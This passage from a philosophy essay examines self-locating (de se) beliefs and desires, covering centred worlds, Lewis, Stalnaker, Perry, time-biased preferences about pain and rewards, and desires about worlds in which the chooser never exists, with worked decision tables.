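These figures show two separate uses for the centre. Of the two goals, only "that I escape" needs centres in its utilities. But a Lingens who wants to save as many as possible still has to describe his options as "I go down" and "I go up", and unless the choices are linked, which one he should take still depends on p.

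### More worlds in place of centres

The most ordinary way to avoid centres is to pick out Lingens by a description. Suppose he notices a hole in his left sock and is certain that the other amnesiac's socks are whole. Worlds where the man with the hole is at Stanford differ, even without centres, from worlds where that man is at Widener, so the eight cases now fall in eight kinds of world. Lingens can aim for the worlds where the man with the hole escapes, and he will choose the same staircase as before.

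This works for anyone who has a description that he is certain fits only himself, as most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that arguments from self-ignorance must rule out every such description, so they involve amnesiacs with identical experiences or universes whose two halves mirror each other. Intuitions about cases this strange may be a weak basis for a theory.

But the description helps Lingens only because he believes that he himself is the man with the hole, which he learned by looking at his own foot. Lewis made the same point about how Lingens might discover where he is. Lingens could come to believe from his books that exactly one person in the world is having experiences of a certain kind, and that this person is in aisle five on the sixth floor at Stanford. To use this, he must also believe that he is having those experiences, which is already a belief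 about himself. Lewis compared the books to a portable map, which has no "you are here" dot but is no less accurate for that. The description of the sock is also no use if the other man might have a hole in his.

Even then, haecceitists can multiply worlds, because they hold that two worlds can be alike in every quality and still differ in which individual is which. Suppose the two amnesiacs are L and M. For each row of the table, a haecceitist recognises one world with L at Stanford and M at Widener, and another with the two men swapped. Cases 1 and 3 are then in different worlds, as are the cases in every other pair. L's preference for escaping becomes a preference for worlds in which L escapes, his credence p becomes the probability of the worlds with L at Stanford, and the values of the staircases do not change.

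Lewis answered this reply in the case of the two gods, and his answer also applies to the library. Even if Lingens knows which world is his, down to the fact that L is at Stanford and M is at Widener, for all he knows he could be either man. The haecceitist may object that if Lingens is L, his sentence "I am at Stanford" expresses a proposition he already knows. Lewis agreed, but said that this does not help Lingens. If Lingens is M, the same sentence expresses the falsehood that M is at Stanford. Since he does not know which man he is, he does not know which proposition his sentence expresses or whether it is true.

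This alternative to centres bears most directly on the decision table. It replaces the de se goal "that I escape" with the de re goal "that L escapes", which is safe as long as the chooser is certain that he is L, as was true of Ann and "Ann's welfare". If he is not certain, we have to divide each of the haecceitist's eight worlds again by whether he is L or M, which gives sixteen cases and reintroduces centres.

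If the dispute is only about the content of a belief, the two descriptions translate into each other. A 2008 blog post, *Stalnaker on self-location*, explains how. We get a content of Lewis's kind by treating haecceitist contents as the same when they differ only in which individuals play which parts. To go the other way, we add the believer and the time of the belief to each of Lewis's centred worlds. The post attributed the haecceitist view to Stalnaker, but a follow-up, *Stalnaker on self-location II*, withdrew the attribution and suggested that the view was closer to Roderick Chisholm's.

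### Centres in the state but not in the content

In his later work, Stalnaker still uses centred worlds to describe a person's state of belief, but he takes the content of the belief to be an ordinary proposition. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* (2019) sets out formally how this differs from Lewis's view. Both describe what Lingens believes by listing the centred worlds compatible with it. Lewis allows the same world to appear twice on the list with different individuals at the centre, but Stalnaker does not. In symbols, Stalnaker requires that if (w, i) and (w, j) are both on the list, then i = j. On his view, anyone who is unsure who he is must therefore also be unsure which world he is in. This makes Lewis's two gods impossible, since each is supposed to know exactly which world is his without knowing who he is in it.

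The paper illustrates this with Lingens growing hungry among the bookshelves. He realises that he is hungry but does not know that Lingens is hungry, because for all he knows Lingens is elsewhere and has just eaten. Two worlds, each with only one centre, are enough to model this. The hungry man at the centre is Lingens in the actual world and Perry in the other, where Lingens has had his lunch. Because Lingens is hungry in only one of these worlds, he does not know whether Lingens is hungry.

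On Stalnaker's view the eight cases in the library need eight worlds, just as they do for the haecceitist, with a mark on one man in each. If Lingens knows nothing that distinguishes the two men, the two worlds of a pair seem to differ only in which individual is which. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker concedes that the approach requires such differences. The sixteen cases do not arise, because each world has only one mark. The probabilities and utilities can stay as they were, so the staircases have the same values.

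Stalnaker's view restricts which credences may go into the table. Suppose Lingens becomes certain of every fact about his world, including that both men will go down. Lewis would still let him have a credence of 0.7 in being the man at Stanford, but Stalnaker would require that credence to be 0 or 1. A real amnesiac is never certain of so much, so the restriction would not affect him.

Another of Stalnaker's reasons concerns communication. Suppose the two amnesiacs manage to speak by telephone, and Lingens, who has just found a signpost, says "I am at Stanford". If the listener ascribed the same property to himself, he too would believe that he was at Stanford, and he would go down when he should go up. On one account, which philosophers call recentring, the listener instead comes to believe something different but suitably related, such as "the man on the telephone is at Stanford". On another,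 decentring, Lingens communicates an ordinary proposition, and each man works out what it means for him. Decentring requires a suitable ordinary proposition for every belief about oneself, and critics doubt that there always is one. On both accounts the listener should conclude that he is at Widener and set p to 0.

Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, think the difficulty for Lewis is worse than this. They argue that if contents are properties, then in many cases nobody could know of any content that believing it would mean agreeing with another person's belief. Such a belief could not be communicated, and they see no sign that real beliefs have this limit. They therefore take propositions to be the objects of belief and knowledge.

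They still regard the self-ascription of properties as an important psychological relation, but they try to explain it in terms of beliefs in propositions together with other facts. On their first account, Lingens ascribes being at Stanford to himself by believing de re that Lingens is at Stanford. On their second account, which they prefer, he does so by believing a particular de dicto proposition. A decision theorist can accept their criticism of Lewis and still label the columns of the table with the properties that Lingens might ascribe to himself.

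Reports of belief cause a different problem for Stalnaker. *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models* tests his models against the principle, which he accepts, that anyone who knows something also knows that he knows it. The principle fails if a name only picks out its bearer. Lingens may know that Lingens is hungry while leaving open a world in which he is Perry and Lingens is somebody else, who does not know that Lingens is hungry. Lingens then knows that Lingens is hungry, but does not know that Lingens knows it. The failure disappears in a language where people can speak of themselves only as "I", and it hardly seems a problem for Lingens's choice of staircase. *Stalnaker on self-location II* remarks that Lewis approached belief from Bayesian decision theory, while others begin with the sentences used to report beliefs. A serious fault in an account of those sentences may not change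 the decision table.

### Perry's states and rules

Perry proposes that each belief has two objects, and he locates the self in the way a person believes something. What we believe depends partly on the state of our minds and partly on our surroundings. Suppose Lingens has learned from his biography that Lingens is at Stanford, and then sees a signpost that says "Stanford, floor six". According to Perry, he need not believe any new proposition. He enters a new state, the one he would express by saying "I am at Stanford", and because he is Lingens, this state gives him a belief he already had. The state matters because it leads him to go down the stairs, which reading the biography did not.

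The state corresponds to the rule that Perry counts as a belief's second object. For the state "I am at Stanford", the rule assigns to each individual i the set f(i) of worlds in which i is at Stanford. Any such rule determines a set of centred worlds, which contains every pair (w, i) where w belongs to f(i). The set also determines the rule, because f(i) contains exactly the worlds paired with i. (When the time matters, the rule assigns a proposition to each individual at each time, and the set contains triples.) A credence of 0.7 in the state "I am at Stanford" is therefore a credence of 0.7 in the corresponding set of centred worlds.

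Perry's theory therefore leaves the decision table unchanged and differs from Lewis's only in what it calls the object of a belief. Lewis advised philosophers who take sentences to be the objects of belief to continue, provided that they admit sentences with words like "I". Perry's theory also faces the problem of how credences should change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the standard rules for updating need to be amended or supplemented, whatever one takes beliefs about oneself to be.

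### Scepticism about a special category

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in their book *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), doubt that these cases reveal anything special about the self. Ofra Magidor defended a similar view in *The Myth of the De Se* (2015). One of their objections is that the phenomenon was already familiar from Gottlob Frege's puzzle about how a person can believe something of an object under one name but not under another. Cappelen and Dever rewrite Perry's supermarket story to show this. A shopper wants to tell Clark Kent that he is making a mess, and keeps walking past Superman while looking for him. When the shopper realises that they are the same man, he stops looking and tells Superman to clean up. His new belief explains what he does, but it is not about himself. Cappelen and Dever argue that whatever theory explains the Superman case should also explain Perry's.

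The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants much of the objection in its reply. If people believe propositions under guises, or ways of thinking of things, and guises solve Frege's puzzle, then perhaps Lewis had no need to change the theory of propositions. But Perry came to believe what he learned in the supermarket under the guise he would express with "I", which is distinct from his name, a description, or the guise "that man". In the library, Lingens may be certain, under the guise "Lingens", that Lingens is at Stanford, and still have a credence of only 0.5 under the guise "I". The second number is the p he needs to compare the staircases. The objection therefore concerns the theory of content, and a decision theorist can label the columns of the table with guises if she prefers.

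Cappelen and Dever's other argument does threaten the table, because in it they deny that beliefs about oneself help explain action. They imagine a god who thinks "the door is closed", whereupon the door closes, and who seems able to act without any thought about itself. Humans cannot do this, so Cappelen and Dever explain differences in how people act by what each person is able to do. If Mike's trousers are on fire, he and his friend Andy may both believe that they are, and both may want Mike to drop to the ground and roll. Mike rolls and Andy does not, because only Mike can make Mike roll. If this explanation covered every case, Lingens could replace "I go down" with "Lingens goes down", and centres would be unnecessary.

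But the explanation has trouble with the case in which Lingens has read his own biography. He believes that Lingens is at Stanford and that the way out is down. He wants Lingens to escape, and he can walk Lingens down the stairs. On the ability account he should set off at once, yet he stays where he is because he does not know that he is Lingens. Cappelen and Dever could reply that he has the belief under the wrong guise, and that only some other guise connects a belief with the body he can move. That guise would then play the role in the table that the centre plays now.

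Their god does show why a human chooser needs the centre. If two amnesiacs were lost, the god could get both out by thinking "the Stanford man is going down and the Widener man is going up". It chooses among the rows of the table directly, so it does not need the columns. Lingens can move only one body, and the effect depends on which body it is.

The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether human beings could act as the god does. Perhaps humans are built so that we cannot act intentionally without thoughts about ourselves, even if other agents could. That may be a question for psychology. The entry also notes that a person's hopes and plans are disproportionately about what happens to one individual and what that individual can do. A theory that includes beliefs about oneself may explain this pattern more simply than one that does not.

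*Demystifying the myth* (2022) defends Perry more sharply, calling Cappelen and Dever "negationists" and their reading of Perry an extreme misinterpretation. It accuses them of distorting Perry's examples to attack the claim that some beliefs include the believer and his situation in time in their content. An attack on that claim would not affect the proposal described above, in which Perry places the difference between Lingens before and after the signpost in Lingens's state of mind.

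### The relation of self-ascription

Lewis's theory also relies on the relation of self-ascription, which receives less attention than the properties. Holton (2015), in *Primitive Self-Ascription*, argues that Lewis has to treat this relation as fundamental and impossible to analyse. It cannot simply be ascribing a property to someone who happens to be oneself, because Kaplan's man at the reflecting glass does that before he realises whom he is watching. Holton (2005) had already noted in a lecture handout that if the basic relation is self-ascription, the content does not need to include the self as well. Cappelen and Dever complain that the unexplained relation, not the new kind of content, solves Lewis's puzzles.

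Talk of centred worlds makes the relation easy to overlook. The mark in case 1 is on the Stanford man, but a set of marked worlds does not by itself explain why the mark should stand for the believer. Holton thinks taking the relation as basic has drawbacks. It requires an almost Cartesian starting point, and it makes some beliefs unmanageably complex, including those expressed with "we" and those in which "I" or "me" is not the subject of the sentence.

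Variables help with some of these. If I believe that Bob persuaded me to vote for myself, I ascribe to myself the property of being an x such that Bob persuaded x to vote for x. "We are lost" is harder, because I can ascribe to myself the property of belonging to a lost group, but this leaves out which group I mean.

In *Understanding self-ascription* (2020), Jackson and Stoljar defend Lewis against the charge that he relies on a mysterious primitive and makes every belief a belief about the believer. They hold that only his proposal about de re belief prompts these worries, and that his separate proposal about de se belief is the one central to his theory. In *De Se Beliefs, Self-Ascription, and Primitiveness* (2017), Wüstholz argues that the usual explanations of self-ascription are circular, beg the question or run into problems about knowledge, and concludes that the only viable option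 is to accept the relation as primitive.

Lewis's theory has a primitive, but so does the ordinary theory of possible worlds. The ordinary theory describes what Ann believes by the set of worlds compatible with her beliefs, and it does not define "compatible with her beliefs" in other terms. Lewis instead uses the set of centred worlds compatible with her beliefs about herself. A critic who rejects his theory merely because it leaves that notion undefined should reject the ordinary theory too.

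The complaint does not affect the arithmetic of the staircases. We gave rain a credence of 0.3 in Ann's umbrella table without explaining what made the credence hers. For Lingens's table, we likewise have to specify that p is his credence and that the centre stands for him. Going down is then worth p to him, even if nobody can say what self-ascription is.

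## Wanting an ordeal to be over

When Lewis wrote about de se desire, he still had graduate admissions to get through, and he knew he would finish them the following Wednesday evening. He expected to go home, sit by the fire, think "Thank goodness that's over!" and be content. The chore would then be over, which he had wanted all along.

While he still had folders to read, he already knew that he lived in a world where the chore ended on that Wednesday, and knowing this did not make him content. By the fire he would know the same history and have the same tastes, so his desire was not for any proposition to be true. The earlier and later stages of the man want the same thing, but only the later one believes he has it. Lewis concluded that they want a property, that of being located after the end of graduate admissions.

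The two centres share a world and an individual and differ only in time. We can write the want as u(w, i, t) = 1 if i has finished the chore in w by time t, and 0 if not. The Monday centre then has value 0 and the Wednesday night centre has value 1. A function of w and i alone would give both centres the same value, so it could not represent the want.

In *Thank goodness that's over*, Prior (1959) observed that the exclamation in his title is quite clear without a date and that adding a date does not capture what it means. Someone who says it on Friday 15 June 1954 is not thankful that the thing ends on that date, which he may have known for weeks. Nor is he thankful that it ends at the same time as his remark, since nobody would care about that. Prior argued that sentences with dates and no tenses cannot express some of what we say, and Lewis turned this into a point about what we want.

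Many philosophers since then have linked such relief to the idea that events really pass from the future into the past. Centred worlds do not require this, because marking a time in a world does not imply an objective fact about which moment is "now", just as marking Ann does not imply an objective fact about which person is "me".

### A painful operation, past or future

Preferring pain to be over can mean preferring a life with more pain in it. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, imagines waking in hospital, where he has gone for a safe but very painful operation. Patients have to cooperate with the surgeon, so they get no anaesthetic, and afterwards a drug makes them forget the last few hours. The nurse knows the facts about two patients but cannot remember which of them Parfit is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He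 hopes he had the ten-hour operation, and he expects most people would hope the same.

The amnesia makes the comparison between past and future pain fair. We can't remember future pain and can only believe it will happen and partly imagine it, so the patient should be limited to the same for past pain. In case readers distrust the drug, Parfit adds a second version without it. The patient remembers suffering for a long time yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and has finished, or he suffered for two hours and has one more to come. He again prefers the first.

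These preferences fit a centred utility function equal to minus the number of hours of pain that i undergoes in w after t. The table compares it with a function that counts all the pain from the operation, whenever it occurs.

| | Past pain | Future pain | Utility if only future pain counts | Utility if all pain counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, operation over | 10 hours | 0 | 0 | −10 |
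| First version, operation to come | 0 | 1 hour | −1 | −1 |
| Second version, operation over | 5 hours | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Second version, an hour to come | 2 hours | 1 hour | −1 | −3 |

If the patient knows nothing that distinguishes him from the other patient, the two possibilities lie in the same world, as they did for Lingens in the library. The time is the same in both, but it is still needed to divide each patient's pain into past and future.

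Giving past pain no weight is a simplification, but a small one for Parfit, who says he is not distressed when he recalls the three days of severe pain he had in 1979. He knows a few people who find it mildly distressing to know they were in pain, but nobody who finds it as bad as anticipating pain.

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2024) gives a version with dates, which makes the effect of time easier to see. Dolores will have either a two-hour operation on Monday or a one-hour operation on Wednesday. On Tuesday, she has forgotten whether she had the Monday operation. The values are then 0 for Monday's operation and −1 for Wednesday's, so she hopes it was Monday's. On the Sunday before, both operations are still in the future, so the same function gives −2 and −1, and she hopes for Wednesday's.

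Time travel raises the question of which time the centre should contain. In another of Podgorski's cases, a patient can have a one-hour operation tomorrow or travel to the Middle Ages and have a two-hour operation there. The second operation would be in the world's past, but she would still have to live through it, and she would gain nothing by choosing it. To fit this judgement, t has to stand for a point in the patient's own life. This question about representation arises even for someone who thinks her preference is foolish.

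### Ten on day 11 or fourteen on day 12

Most people also care more about the near future than the distant future. Suppose Ann values a reward at its size divided by (1 + days of delay). She can have a reward of 10 on day 11 or one of 14 on day 12.

| Day on which Ann compares them | 10 on day 11 | 14 on day 12 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 14/13 = 1.08 | The later reward |
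| Day 9 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 14/4 = 3.50 | The later reward |
| Day 10 | 10/2 = 5.00 | 14/3 = 4.67 | The earlier reward |

The later reward is 1.4 times as large, and Ann has to wait one more day for it. On day 0 the extra day raises the number she divides by from 12 to 13, an increase of about 8 per cent, so she prefers the larger reward. On day 10 it raises that number from 2 to 3, an increase of 50 per cent, so she prefers the smaller one.

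Parfit describes the same pattern with a plaster on his leg. Five minutes beforehand he resolves to wrench it off, preferring a moment of agony to long discomfort, but when the time comes he eases it off hair by hair. Podgorski reports evidence that people's discounting is closer to a curve of this general kind than to a constant rate. A constant rate would produce no reversal. If each day's delay took a fifth off the value of a reward, 14 a day later would always be worth as much as 11.2 a day earlier, and Ann would prefer the 14 on every day up to day 11.

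Ann uses one centred utility function throughout. It assigns to (w, i, t) the reward that i receives in w, divided by one plus the number of days from t until i receives it. This function ranks the world with the later reward first when t is day 0 and the world with the earlier reward first when t is day 10. The conflict between Ann on day 0 and Ann on day 10 has the same form as her conflict with Bob over paradise, except that the two centres differ in t instead of i.

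Parfit used this similarity against the Self-interest Theory, which holds that each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves. Its defenders want to criticise a man he calls Proximus, who knowingly puts off pains even though this makes them worse. The obvious criticism is that a pain is no less painful for being further off, but the same is true of a pain that someone else feels. Proximus can ask why his concern may depend on who feels a pain but not on when. In terms of centred worlds, the defenders' utility function depends on i, and they object to his because it also depends on t. They may have a good reason to treat i and t differently, but that reason cannot be how painful the pain is.

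Another objection is that Ann can lose money. Suppose she holds a ticket for the earlier reward. On day 0 she would pay a small fee to swap it for the later one, and on day 10 she would pay again to swap back. She would end up with her original ticket and two fees poorer, which is worse by her own standards on both days. Ann and Bob could lose money in the same way if they took turns paying to switch between their two worlds, but nobody would conclude that either was irrational. Whether the objection works against one person depends on whether standards of rationality apply to a whole life or only to each moment of it. The philosopher Brian Hedden holds the second view, on which neither of Ann's payments was a mistake.

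### When the preference itself changes

Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, describe a child who wanted to be a firefighter and now prefers to be a tax accountant. If she learned something about fires or tax, her credences in worlds have changed, and what she fundamentally wants may be the same. But Strohmaier and Messerli argue that people's wants sometimes change without new information about something they already wanted. When that happens, the utility function itself changes. Ann's utility function stayed the same, and she only had to learn that day 10 had arrived.

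Ann's choices on successive days do not reveal which kind of change has occurred. We could write any series of daily rankings as one centred function, even if her tastes changed halfway through, because the function may assign any numbers to different times. A misleading calendar would help to distinguish the cases. If it convinces Ann on day 0 that it is day 10, she will ask for the earlier reward at once, because she believes it is only a day away. By contrast, a child who wants to be a firefighter, and whose tastes will change as she grows up, will not want to be an accountant merely because someone has persuaded her that she is thirty.

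A change in someone's attitude to delay can even keep their ranking of worlds the same. Podgorski points out that people who discount unevenly can avoid reversals if they become more patient as time passes. If Ann's attitude changed so that by day 10 she treated the wait from day 11 to day 12 as she did on day 0, the later reward would still be worth about 1.29 times as much as the earlier one, and she would stick to her choice. Some philosophers hold that such changes are irrational, but Podgorski finds no good argument for this that does not assume its conclusion.

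The distinction may matter for how Ann should regard her later choice. Someone who expects to care less about her career when she is older can see this as a loss of resolve. On day 0 Ann finds it harder to dismiss her day-10 preference as a mistake, because it comes from the attitude to delay she already has. Podgorski suggests that the objection about lost fees would be better if it criticised her for endorsing both preferences at once, but adds that it is unclear what "endorsing" would have to mean.

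### Is it irrational to want pain to be past?

Latham and colleagues distinguish arguments that a preference about time is arbitrary from arguments that it can leave people worse off (*Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*). The survey *Bias Towards the Future* explains that critics model the charge of arbitrariness on an older objection to caring more about the near future. If a pain's distance from the present is no reason to care more or less about it, it is hard to see why whether it is past or future should be. Greene and Sullivan (2015) conclude in *Against Time Bias* that anyone who rejects the preference for nearer pleasures should be completely neutral about time.

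The natural reply is that we care more about future pain than past pain because we can affect only the future. But Parfit points out that a prisoner who will certainly be tortured this afternoon does not regard the torture as if it were already over. One can answer that attitudes are too coarse to fit every case, and that attending to what we can change generally helps us. This answer would also justify caring more about pains in the near future, since we have less time to prevent them.

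Others look for a difference between past and future in the nature of time. If events are merely earlier or later than one another, preferring pain to be in the past is like preferring it to be on one's left. If time really passes, the difference is deeper, but Podgorski argues that the main theories on which time passes do not explain the preference. According to presentism, only the present exists, so past and future pains are equally unreal. According to the growing block theory, the past is real and the future is not, which would be a reason to worry more about past pain. Hardly anyone believes the theory that would help most, which says that the future is real and the past is not.

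A follower of Hume can reply that basic preferences need no reasons, but must then tolerate the preferences of Garfield, a character of Podgorski's. Garfield prefers an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday to one with anaesthetic on a Monday, simply because he hates pain on Mondays. His utilities depend on the date of the pain, not the date at the centre, so we could represent them without t.

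All of these arguments are compatible with including a time in the centre. Greene and Sullivan's neutral person has a special kind of centred utility function, one that gives a life the same value at every time t. Their dispute with Dolores is about which utility functions a rational person may have.

In *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, Dougherty (2015) criticises the preference because we have to trade pain and pleasure against other goods. Parfit had noted that we do not have this preference about events that give us pride or shame. Suppose Ann would accept an hour of pain, but not ten, to finish a book. Once the pain is over and no longer matters to her, she would rather have had the ten hours and the book than neither. Dougherty argues that reason requires a fixed exchange rate between such goods. Someone who thinks past pain matters less can reply that the rate should change when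 the pain is over, so Dougherty needs an independent argument that it should not.

Podgorski retells an earlier argument of Dougherty's about people who dislike risk. Suppose Dolores gives each operation a probability of one half and would accept a nasty taste to make her worst outcome better and her best outcome worse by the same amount. On Sunday she takes a pill that shortens the Monday operation by ten minutes and lengthens the Wednesday one by ten. On Tuesday, still not knowing which operation is hers, she can take a second pill. It shortens the Wednesday operation by ten minutes, but if she has already had the Monday operation, it causes ten minutes of pain on Wednesday. Without it she has 0 or 70 minutes of pain to come, and with it 10 or 60, so she takes it.

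| Total pain | No pills | First pill only | Both pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation on Monday | 120 minutes | 110 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Operation on Wednesday | 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes |

The two pills cancel out, so Dolores has put up with two nasty tastes for nothing. But her dislike of risk might be to blame. The doubts about Ann's lost fees apply here too, because each pill was a sensible choice on the day she took it.

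Parfit thought our preference for pain to be in the past was bad for us, even if it was not irrational. He imagined a man called Timeless, who is distressed as much by a reminder of a past month of agony as by news of a future one, and who takes as much pleasure in past enjoyment as in enjoyment to come. Timeless would never be relieved that something was over. But he could forget most of the bad things in his past and dwell on the good ones, whereas we have to think about bad things in the future in order to prevent them. He would also have more to look back on as he grew old and had less to look forward to. Even if this makes his life better, it does not show that Dolores is mistaken to hope that her operation was on Monday. Grief also makes people unhappy, and Parfit did not think this made it irrational.

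## Preferring a world in which one does not exist

A centre can be placed on a person at any moment of their life, but not in a world where they never live. Yet people have preferences about worlds that don't contain them. In *Selfless Desires*, Nolan (2005) compares two worlds in which he was never conceived. In the first, kidnappers separate his parents and torture them to death. In the second, his parents stay together and are happy, despite learning that they can never have children. He much prefers the second.

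### A world without Ann

Ann and Bob both exist in all three worlds of the original table. We can add two worlds in which Ann never exists. In world 4, Bob lives in paradise, and in world 5, he lives outside it with a welfare of 0. Suppose Ann cares only about Bob's welfare.

| | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare | Utility with Ann at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| World 4 | Ann never exists | 10 | Undefined |
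| World 5 | Ann never exists | 0 | Undefined |

Ann's goal would give world 4 a value of 10 and world 5 a value of 0. But Ann exists in neither world, so there is no centred world (w, Ann, t) that could have either value.

Nolan describes an offer that Ann could not evaluate without the missing numbers. A charlatan claims to have a time machine that can change the past and erase a person from it. The belief that this is possible may be incoherent, but Nolan thinks it is not so obviously incoherent that nobody could hold it. Suppose Ann's credence that the machine works is 0.5. If she accepts and it works, the result is world 4. If it fails or she refuses, she stays in world 3. The table shows three ways to calculate the value of accepting, both for this machine and for one that would lead to world 5.

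| Treatment of the world without Ann | Accept, if the machine leads to world 4 | Accept, if it leads to world 5 | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count Bob's welfare there | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 4 |
| Leave it out and rescale the probabilities | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Give it a utility of 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Given what she wants, Ann should accept if the machine leads to world 4 and refuse if it leads to world 5. If we leave out the world without her, she is indifferent in both cases, and if we assign it a utility of 0, she refuses in both. Neither method distinguishes a world where Bob thrives from one where he doesn't. The world without Ann lacks a probability as well as a utility, because her credences in centred worlds add up to only 0.5 if she accepts.

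### What the wish becomes on Lewis's account

Lewis replaces the wish that Bob thrive with the wish to inhabit a world where Bob thrives. Ann inhabits neither world 4 nor world 5, so this wish gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. Nolan objects that this turns a desire that terrible things not happen into a desire not to be around when they do, which he calls "cosmic squeamishness". He thinks Lewis makes this mistake when he compares the saintly crusader with the snob, because the crusader wants there to be no avoidable misery, whether or not she exists.

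Some people do have the self-regarding desire. Nolan imagines someone who is glad that the Axis lost the Second World War only because he would not have been born if it had won. Someone who hates dictatorship would want the Axis to lose even in worlds without her. The two might agree completely about which worlds they would like to live in. Nolan concludes that we can't avoid the objection by comparing everything a person wants instead of one desire at a time, since two whole systems of desire can agree about everything except worlds without the person who has them.

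Sadsack, a character of Nolan's who wants most of all never to have existed, poses a more direct problem for Lewis. Nothing in any possible world has the property of not existing there. If Lewis uses the empty set as the object of Sadsack's desire, he makes it a desire for something impossible, although there are plenty of possible worlds without Sadsack. The property of inhabiting a world without Sadsack doesn't help either, because although many things have it, Sadsack would have to be something he could not be to have it. Nolan points out that a man who wished to be the number two, or to be Lewis's poached egg, would also want to be something he could not be, without wanting not to exist.

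In *Centering and self-ascription*, Schwarz replies that the trouble comes from reading Lewis's properties as things we want to be true of ourselves. When Schwarz wishes there were no sentient life, the content of his wish can be a property that plants, rocks or regions of space-time have in worlds without sentient life. The property is consistent, and he sees no reason why it could not be the content of a desire. On this approach, we could record Ann's utility for world 4 at the centre occupied by Bob, or by a tree.

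This works for Ann's present goal, which assigns the same utility to every centre in a world. It fails if she has lost her memory, does not know whether she is Ann or Bob, and wants her own welfare. Bob's centre in world 4 then has a utility of 10, because that is how much she values being Bob there. She needs a different utility for the possibility that she is Ann and does not exist in that world. Schwarz would presumably question whether she can have a preference about that possibility, since he is unsure what would count as evidence for a genuine de se desire not to exist.

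### When the gap affects a choice

For Lewis, a desire is a state that causes certain behaviour. The desire never to have existed is never satisfied while anyone has it, so it is hard to see what behaviour it could produce. Nolan answers that it could explain a person's resentment of their parents or regret about their own life. It could also follow from a broader desire that affects behaviour. If someone destroys thinking creatures wherever she can and tries to prevent new ones from coming into existence, we can understand her when she says she would rather not have existed either.

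Nolan concedes that when we choose, we normally know that we exist, so every outcome we are considering contains us at some time. A follower of Lewis can therefore say that the simpler theory works for practical purposes even if it misdescribes some desires. Nolan accepts that it is adequate for some purposes, but he denies that predicting behaviour is the only reason to study desire, since we also want to know whether the humanitarian really resembles the snob.

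Nolan thinks the difference can also affect predictions. Someone deciding whether to read a novel in which the Axis wins might consider how she expects to react to it. Or suppose two people are each offered a life in which they never meet anyone poor. One wants there to be no poverty, and the other wants only not to be in a world with poverty. Nolan guesses that the second person is more likely to accept, though he admits this is a hunch about which desires tend to occur together. In these examples, preferences about worlds without us are useful evidence about people, but the chooser still exists in every outcome of the choice, so we can calculate expected utilities from centred worlds in the usual way.

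The gap affects the calculation when the chooser thinks an option might make it true that she never existed. Besides the time machine, Nolan imagines a humanitarian who hallucinates that God is offering her a prize if she agrees never to have existed. Her choice may depend on whether the prize is universal happiness or victory for the Axis. She is confused about what she can bring about, but we can still use her preferences to predict her choice.

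*Defending Functional Decision Theory* quotes a case from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* that does not depend on a hallucination. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and, like him, followed functional decision theory. The theory evaluates an option by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure recommended it wherever that procedure is used. If the theory had advised against having children, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so the theory advises him to have children.

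Suppose a miserable life is worth 2 to him, a contented one 10, and never existing x, and that the probability that he would never have existed is 0.9 if functional decision theory advises against children and 0 if it advises having them. Advice in favour then has an expected utility of 2, and advice against has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9x = 1 + 0.9x. The theory therefore advises him to have children only if x is below about 1.1. The evidential and causal methods don't need x, because the man already knows that he exists, so they compare 2 with 10 and advise against. Schwarz uses the case as an objection to functional decision theory, but calculating what the theory advises requires giving non-existence a utility.

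### Keeping two kinds of object

The simplest repair is to give up Lewis's claim that all desires are about oneself. Ann can then have one utility function v(w) for whole worlds and another, s(w, i, t), for centred worlds. If she cares about both Bob's welfare and her own, v is Bob's welfare and s is hers. We add v and s where she exists and use v alone where she doesn't. World 3 is worth 4 + 4 = 8 and world 4 is worth 10, so the time machine is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 and Ann accepts.

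The zero of an ordinary utility scale is arbitrary, but here the zero of s affects what Ann should do. If we add 5 to every value of s, world 3 is worth 13 and world 4 is still worth 10. The machine is then worth 11.5 and refusing 13, so Ann refuses. We therefore have to decide which kind of life would be exactly as good for Ann, from her own point of view, as never existing before we can calculate anything. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists has a welfare of zero or no welfare at all. All the repairs leave this question open because they allow for the missing number without specifying it.

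Probability can cause trouble even without centres. In Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, a proposition has no desirability if the agent gives it a credence of 0. Ann is normally certain that she exists, so the proposition that she never existed has no desirability for her. Nolan suggests amending the theory slightly to allow probabilities conditional on something with a credence of 0. Ann can then assign a desirability to never having existed, while being certain that she does exist.

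This repair makes the theory less uniform and still can't express everything Sadsack might want. If he loses his memory, he may still wish that he himself had never existed, without wishing this of the man people call Sadsack. A commenter on Schwarz's post observed that whole worlds provide at best a de dicto version of this wish. Nolan similarly concludes that de se contents should sometimes distinguish between possibilities in which the person is absent.

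### Worlds with an empty centre

The same commenter suggested allowing centred worlds with nobody at the centre. World 4 then appears once with Bob at the centre and once with the centre empty, which we can write as (w, –). If Ann doesn't know whether she is Ann or Bob, Bob's centre stands for the possibility that she is Bob and the empty centre for the possibility that she is missing. Sadsack wants the set of all worlds with an empty centre. We can calculate expected utility by adding a term to the usual formula for these worlds:

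D(X) = Σ P(w, i, t | X) · u(w, i, t) + Σ P(w, – | X) · u(w, –).

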